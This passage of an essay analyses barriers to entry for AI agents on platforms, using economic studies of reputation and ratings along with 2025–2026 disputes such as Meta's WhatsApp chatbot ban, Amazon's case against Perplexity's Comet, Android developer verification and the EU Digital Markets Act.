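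Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the regulation reduces app usage and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

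A loss as large as a third implies that many of the missing apps would have found users. If developers could predict which apps would fail, a higher fixed cost would mostly remove apps that nobody wanted. Steam's experience also suggests that successful products are hard to pick in advance, so a rule that deters mostly small entrants can still keep out products that would have become popular.

These estimates depend on the GDPR having caused the fall. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group and lacks a key variable, and argues that other factors may better explain the changes in the Play Store. It concludes that the study probably overestimates the number of exits. The lack of a control group also weakens the estimate for new apps. A count of new apps includes those from established developers, so it doesn't show how much of the burden fell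 on newcomers.

### A rarer badge on eBay

In 2009 eBay made its badge for good sellers harder to get. In *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) compared product categories by how many sellers lost the badge. Entry rose after the change, and rose more in categories where more sellers had lost the badge. In an earlier draft, they reported that the increase continued until the market reached a new steady state, and that overall quality rose slightly.

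A stricter rule could help newcomers here because it restricted the badge rather than entry. Newcomers start without the badge, so buyers judge them partly by the other sellers who lack it. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the top half have the badge, those without it average 25. If only the top tenth have it, those without it average 45, so buyers have less reason to avoid an unknown seller.

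Entrants also varied more in quality, with more very good and more very poor ones, probably because the best could hope to earn a more valuable badge while the worst benefited from being grouped with better sellers. For a platform worried about attackers, some of the extra entry may therefore be unwelcome. Categories where many sellers lost the badge may also have differed in other ways that attracted newcomers, which weakens the comparison between categories.

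A badge can also help newcomers who can earn one. Elfenbein found that the top-seller badge on eBay's UK site helped sellers more when they had short records and when few others in their category had it. A badge for passing a test could therefore make up for a short history, but one that requires years of sales mostly protects incumbents.

### Paying for a first record

The strongest evidence about accumulated records comes from an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Pallais randomly selected and hired 952 of the 3,767 workers who had applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs at $3 an hour or less, then gave them either detailed or brief public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved a worker's later employment, as did receiving a more detailed evaluation. Because the choice was random, differences in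 ability are unlikely to explain the result.

At those wages, the first job cost at most $30 per worker, or $28,560 in total. An ordinary employer has little reason to offer it, because that employer pays for the trial while competitors can read the evaluation for free. Pallais concludes that the benefits to the market exceeded the cost under plausible assumptions. The effect on the whole market is less certain than the effect on the workers hired, because some of their later jobs might otherwise have gone to other freelancers.

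Newcomers could accept low wages to get a trial, but few do. In *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) found that the novice freelancers they surveyed expected employers to see a low wage as a sign of poor work and were unsure of their own abilities.

Low prices can also make ratings less informative. In the model in *Harvesting Ratings*, customers rate value for money, so a poor seller can get good ratings by charging little at first. Later customers can't tell whether a rating reflects good work or a low price, which discourages good newcomers. Making it easier to leave a rating worsens the problem because it produces more ratings that are each less informative. Agent markets may be especially prone to this because buying agents could rate every purchase automatically.

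Buyers can also change how much a supplier's record counts. Governments worry that favouring suppliers with good past performance will shut out new firms. *Past performance and entry in procurement* (Butler, Carbone and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does, using a laboratory game where suppliers competed on price and quality. Some rules that rewarded past performance hindered entry, but well-designed ones could increase both entry and quality. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation and Entry in Procurement*, allowed entrants to start with a positive score.

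Suppose a buyer treats a bid from a supplier with a perfect record as if it were $10 lower. If that supplier bids $100, a newcomer with no score has to bid below $90 to win. If newcomers start with half the maximum score, a bid just below $95 is enough. The supplier with the perfect record keeps a $5 advantage, so it still has a reason to do good work.

A laboratory game can only suggest how real suppliers would respond, with more money at stake and more ways to exploit the rule. The starting score would also be risky on an open platform. A government usually knows which company it is dealing with, but an agent's operator may be able to register again for free. A cheat whose score has fallen to zero could then regain the $5 advantage under a new name, so a generous starting score is safe only where identities are hard to replace. By contrast, Friedman and Resnick's dues make newcomers start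 worse off.

### When more reviews deter entry

*Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) presents a model in which a platform discourages entry by displaying every review. Each new firm pays a fixed cost to enter before anyone knows whether its quality is high or low. Its rating is the probability that its quality is high, given its reviews. Prices are fixed, and each firm can serve only a limited number of customers.

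When a platform displays ratings in full, customers who use them visit only firms above a certain threshold. Those firms already sell at capacity, so the reviews they keep collecting can only hurt them. Firms below the threshold need reviews to reach it, but get them only from the few customers who choose at random. Newcomers would prefer to get reviews quickly until they reach the threshold and few after that, but full display does the opposite.

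The best rule of the kind Vellodi considers is "tenure", under which the platform counts every review until a firm reaches a set rating, then stops counting. This threshold is higher than the one customers use under full display, but a firm that reaches it can't fall back below it. Newcomers benefit because a successful entrant keeps its customers, which makes it easier to recover the cost of entry.

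Tenure also protects some bad firms. Suppose 1,000 firms enter, 300 of them good, and the platform grants tenure at a rating of 60%. If no firm closes early, 500 eventually get tenure, and 200 of those are bad. In the model, customers accept this because the tenured firms can serve everyone, whereas under full display many customers would find the best firms already booked.

The result depends on fixed prices. If firms can set their own prices, newcomers can attract customers with discounts, and Vellodi finds that full display is then best. In that case, the lowest-rated firms that still make sales pay customers to try them. Agents that quote a price for each request fit the flexible-price version better, although an agent that paid its customers would also attract fake ones.

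Vellodi also assumes that reviews are honest and that a firm's quality never changes. But an agent's quality may change with its next update, and its owner may sell it to an attacker. A platform that tried tenure would therefore have to keep acting on reports of fraud and start counting reviews again after a major change.

### When the best seller can be copied

Human sellers have limited time, which leaves some customers for newcomers, but a successful agent's operator can start more copies. Under Vellodi's tenure rule, there are just enough established firms to serve all customers, which means 100 firms if each can serve 1% of customers, but only two if each can serve half. Each of those two places is worth 50 times as much, so large investors may still want to compete for one, but small developers, who can't afford many failures, may not.

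Operators who run many copies of an agent can also spread fixed costs across them. If a platform charges $500 to review a piece of agent software, an operator with 1,000 identical copies pays 50 cents per copy, while a newcomer with one agent pays $500. Charging for every copy would remove this advantage, but operators would pay repeatedly for the same review.

Trial jobs, Pallais's remedy, could be much cheaper for agents, since each job may take minutes and one evaluation covers every identical copy. But if the platform assigns trial jobs by random draw, an attacker can enter many accounts. If 100 honest newcomers enter one account each and an attacker enters 900, the attacker gets 90% of the jobs on average. To prevent this, the platform would have to draw operators rather than accounts, which again requires knowing who the operators are.

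ClawHub grew more than twentyfold between the start of February and the end of May 2026, although it scanned new submissions for most of that time, so automated review didn't stop publishers from arriving. But OpenClaw was popular, and without a similar registry that didn't scan, nobody can tell how many more skills ClawHub would have had without scanning. The drop in new agents' activity on Moltbook mostly reflects the first-day limits and doesn't show whether those agents stayed or found an audience.

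Registrations can give a misleading picture of concentration, since one account received about 14% of the ERC-8004 identities on Base and then passed nearly all of them on. Purchases are more informative. In Ramji and colleagues' payment data, at least 22% of the existing buyers who bought something during a 30-day period paid a seller they had never used before. These buyers were willing to try unfamiliar sellers, at least for payments of about a cent. But some of those sellers may have been large incumbents, so a better measure would be the share of spending that goes to sellers in their first few months.

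## When the platform owner competes with the agents it admits

The most powerful incumbent on a platform may be its owner. Meta sets the terms on which businesses can use WhatsApp and also offers its own assistant, Meta AI, inside the app. Amazon decides which shopping agents to allow in its store and has built its own. Such an owner can profit from refusing an honest rival even if doing so makes nobody safer.

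Suppose a marketplace owner is deciding whether to ban an outside agent with 10,000 customers. The ban would save the owner $20,000 a year in fraud losses but cost it $50,000 in commissions. An owner without its own agent would tolerate the fraud, because the ban would leave it $30,000 worse off. Now suppose the owner sells a competing agent, and 40% of the banned agent's customers would switch to it, each bringing in $30 a year. The ban would then earn the owner an extra $120,000, leaving it $90,000 better off. The fraud is the same in both cases, and the owner can truthfully say the ban reduces it.

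### Telling a security rule from an exclusionary one

A rule that agents may not act in a customer's account without the owner's permission could keep out thieves, competitors or both. Its wording doesn't settle which, so an outsider has to look at how the owner applies it. Four questions help:

1. **Does the rule bind the owner's own agent?** Fees need particular care here. If a platform charges five cents for each reply, a chatbot that sends a customer 20 replies a day owes $30 a month for that customer. The owner's chatbot can be charged the same fee, but the money never leaves the company.
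2. **Is the rule no stricter than the risk needs?** If agents are overloading the servers, a cap on requests solves the problem regardless of who built them.
3. **Does the owner give reasons?** They should be specific enough for a refused operator to fix the fault or dispute it.
4. **Can an outsider check compliance?** Otherwise the owner can apply a fair rule strictly to rivals and loosely to itself.

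Stricter rules for outside agents don't prove that the owner wants to exclude competitors. An owner can read its own agent's code and switch it off at once, which may justify giving that agent more freedom. Some rules are also too strict only because someone wrote them in a hurry.

### WhatsApp and general-purpose chatbots

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for companies that reach customers through WhatsApp's business tools. A hotel could still have an AI answer guests' questions, but a company whose main product on WhatsApp was an AI assistant had to leave by mid-January 2026. This excluded OpenAI's ChatGPT, among others. Meta argued that the chatbots strained systems built for a different purpose, and that people could easily reach them elsewhere.

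In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Meta then offered to readmit rivals for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued. Meta had five working days to comply with the order, the first such interim order since 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026).

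The terms do badly on equal treatment because Meta AI could stay. They also look stricter than the risk required. A large airline's customer-service bot may send more messages than a small start-up's assistant, yet Meta admitted the bot and refused the assistant. If the problem was the load on its servers, Meta could have limited each company's messages. Outsiders couldn't test Meta's stated reason without data on WhatsApp's traffic. The Commission, which can demand such data, rejected the argument about technical pressure, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. It also rejected Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the fee gave them meaningful access.

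Meta's best argument is that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies now get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The order helps rich rivals as well as small ones, and a fee based on what the messages cost Meta might have been fairer than a ban or free access. The Commission was concerned about speed, since a start-up that loses its customers in 2026 gains little from winning a case in 2029.

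The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. Because the order is temporary, it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law.

### Amazon and shopping agents

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

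Amazon argues that an application that buys from other businesses on customers' behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares such applications to food delivery apps that place orders with restaurants. Perplexity counters that Amazon wants to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). According to FindLaw, Amazon disputes that advertising was its main concern and says Perplexity's assistant would make shopping worse.

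Amazon's own products make it awkward for the company to object to outside agents such as Perplexity's. Its Alexa for Shopping assistant has appeared by default in the store's search since May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). It also has an experimental agent, "Buy for Me", that makes purchases from other retailers (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*). In early 2026 some independent shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Under the same opt-out rule, Perplexity would have stayed out of Amazon's store once Amazon objected. But Amazon's objection would be more convincing if it asked shops before listing their products.

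Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes. This rule does not seem stricter than necessary, because honest operators can comply with almost no effort and it helps Amazon trace problems. But Amazon wanted to exclude Perplexity altogether. Like an overly strict list of approved agents, that gives honest operators a reason to hide. If Amazon guaranteed access to identified agents that met published conditions, it could treat unlabelled agents with more suspicion.

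On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. It wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful agents entering secure systems. The court refused on 10 September.

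Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An independent auditor could probably settle that disagreement by examining the software. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, but that harm is mostly commercial.

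According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI. This suggests Amazon isn't singling out Perplexity, but all four companies compete with Alexa for Shopping.

### Identity checks for Android developers

Google makes Android and runs its main app store, Google Play. Since 30 September 2026 it has required developers to verify their identity before people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install their apps in the usual way, even from other stores. The rule covers certified devices, which Google has approved to ship with its apps (Keverenge 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It expands worldwide in January 2027 (Pogorelec 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). The rule applies to all kinds of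 apps, including agents, so an independent developer of a phone assistant will need to verify their identity to reach most customers.

According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against Google's registration rule, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, provide government identification, show evidence of their private signing key and list the identifiers of all their apps. Google argues that anonymous developers can return under a new name whenever it blocks their malware. It says it found over 50 times more malware from internet sources than on Google Play. This shows that apps from outside the store are riskier on average, but not how much of the difference identity checks would remove, and an attacker can still pay someone else to register.

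F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, has called Google's developer verification rule an existential threat. It builds many apps from their published source code and signs them with its own key. Google's system links each app identifier to a verified developer, so either the app's author has to register or F-Droid has to claim the identifier of an app that someone else wrote. F-Droid says it can't force authors to register and shouldn't take over their identifiers. It is still developing the store. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite of its app.

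A rule that is worded the same for everyone can still favour the platform owner. Google's identity verification rule formally applies to its own apps, but verifying itself takes Google no effort. Google Play already checked its developers' identities, so the change adds little work for Google's store and a lot for a store that relies on volunteers.

People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, so the warning on Keep Android Open's main page that there will be "no opt-out" is too strong. The flow is deliberately slow. As Google described it in March 2026, the user has to restart the phone and wait a day, which makes it harder for a phone scammer to rush a victim. This exception makes the rule much less strict than a ban, but if only one in ten potential users completes the process, an unregistered developer loses the other nine. Google could reduce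 the burden further by accepting identity checks from independent issuers, so that developers wouldn't have to register with a competitor.

Google has published its reasons and requirements, which puts it ahead of Amazon and Meta on that point. An outsider can also test whether a registered app installs normally, but it is much harder to find out whether Google investigates complaints against its rivals more eagerly than complaints against its partners.

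### Access duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", which are large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Four of these duties bear on entry rules:

| Duty | Services it covers | What security allows |
|---|---|---|
| Let users install other apps and app stores | Operating systems | Strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the device or operating system |
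| Give outside products the same hardware and software features as the gatekeeper's own, free of charge | Operating systems and virtual assistants | Strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system, assistant or features |
| Publish fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access for businesses | App stores, search engines and social networks | No separate exception, but a justified safety condition can be fair |
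| Connect with other messaging services that ask for it | Messaging services | Strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect security and privacy |

The gatekeeper must justify any security measure it takes under the first two duties, which in effect makes whether a rule is too strict a legal question that the owner has to answer. For Android verification in Europe, Google would need to show that identity checks on every developer are strictly necessary and that a narrower measure, such as checking only apps that ask for risky permissions, would not be enough.

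In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to spell out what the duty to share features requires for AI services on Android, where Google's Gemini competes with outside assistants. Parallel proceedings concern Google's duty to share search data, including whether chatbot providers qualify to receive the data. The Commission uses such proceedings to specify how a company should comply, not to accuse it of a breach.

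The DMA has large gaps for agents. Its messaging duty helps one messaging service connect to another, but doesn't help a chatbot reach WhatsApp's users. The WhatsApp case therefore rests on the EU's older ban on abusing a dominant position, which requires the Commission to prove dominance and likely harm. The DMA's duty to offer fair terms doesn't extend to marketplaces, so it wouldn't have given Perplexity a right to enter Amazon's store. That duty also covers only designated services, and a young skill registry like ClawHub is far too small to be designated.

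### Refusal to deal and unauthorised access in the United States

American law generally lets even a monopolist choose its trading partners. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, because turning away profitable sales suggested that it wanted to weaken its rival. In *Trinko* (2004), the court described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

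In Aspen Skiing, the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. The developer of a chatbot that WhatsApp had admitted and then expelled would be in a position closer to the fourth mountain's owner than Perplexity is, because Amazon never agreed to work with Perplexity's Comet browser. Even that developer would have a hard case if Meta could give a plausible business reason for the expulsion.

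A platform owner that is free to refuse an agent can't always use anti-hacking law against one that comes anyway. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. To win a civil claim, the owner must also show that the intruder obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

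Amazon's claim failed because the court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using Comet's assistant as a tool. When a customer asks the assistant to find a product, the customer's own browser requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of "access" could make customers criminals for using an AI browser.

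Two earlier cases show where the boundary might lie. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. In *BrandTotal*, a lower court found no unauthorised access by a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. Comet's assistant does more than that extension, but it also runs on the user's own machine, which mattered most to the court. A court might rule differently on an agent that logs in from its developer's servers. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents on customers' machines, where platforms find it hardest to tell them from people. The ruling does not protect a person who logs in with a stolen password, because that person has nobody's permission.

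The ruling did not affect contract claims. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. LinkedIn could not use the act to stop hiQ from collecting public profiles, but it later won $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that hiQ had breached its user agreement. Amazon's position is more complicated because its customers, rather than Perplexity's software, agreed to its conditions. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might pursue those customers instead. He thinks site owners need legal backing to fend off hostile attacks but will claim more of it than they need.

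### Remedies and the openings they give attackers

Published criteria would help most where the owner's only stated condition is that agents get its permission. If Amazon required agents to identify themselves, keep passwords encrypted and confirm each purchase with the customer, Perplexity could either comply or explain why it wouldn't. As with ClawHub's scan results, attackers could use the criteria, so the owner should keep secret the signals it uses to catch agents that break the rules.

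Independent reviewers could check whether the secret part is fair. A US court tried something similar in October 2024, after a jury sided with the game company Epic against Google over competition between Android app stores. The court's injunction provided for a three-person technical committee. Each company would choose one member, and those two would choose the third. Epic and Google later proposed a settlement with different terms. Attackers would have reason to bribe or hack the reviewers, who would know how the platform detects fraud. An attacker could also appeal a suspension just to gain time. At the $600 an hour stolen in the earlier revocation example, an agent that stayed active during a ten-day review would steal $144,000. The suspension should therefore stand during the review, and the owner should compensate an honest operator if the reviewers overturn it.

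**Equal treatment of the owner's agent** removes the advantage that makes exclusion profitable. But the owner's agent may have powers that would be dangerous to give to outside agents. Suppose it can spend $1,000 without asking the customer, and the platform extends this to 20 outside agents. A hijacker then needs to break into only the least secure of the 21. The owner could instead lower the limit to $100 for all 21 agents. Customers would have to confirm more purchases, but the owner's agent would face the same limit, so the owner would have a reason not to set it too low.

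Requiring access on fair terms prevents the owner from replacing a ban with an unaffordable price. But it also caps what the owner can charge an attacker and makes it harder to refuse an applicant on a suspicion the owner can't prove. WhatsApp's "service messages" are free, but a company can send them only in reply to someone who has recently written to it. This reduces the risk of free access by ruling out unsolicited spam, though a fake assistant could still collect whatever people tell it. Fair terms can still include a bond or a low starting limit, as long as these depend on the agent's exposure and not on whether it competes with the owner.

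**Portable records** let an agent refused or mistreated by one platform take its history to another. The DMA already gives businesses a right to data they generate on a gatekeeper's service, but it doesn't oblige other platforms to trust that data. They have good reason to be careful, because an attacker could build a flawless record on a lax marketplace or set up a marketplace to issue fake ones. If a fake history costs $200 to create and ten platforms each let its holder handle $500 of customers' money, the attacker can steal $5,000. A receiving platform could reduce this risk by letting a good outside record shorten an agent's probation but not raise the amount of money it may handle at first. It could go further if the issuing platform agreed to cover losses from false records.
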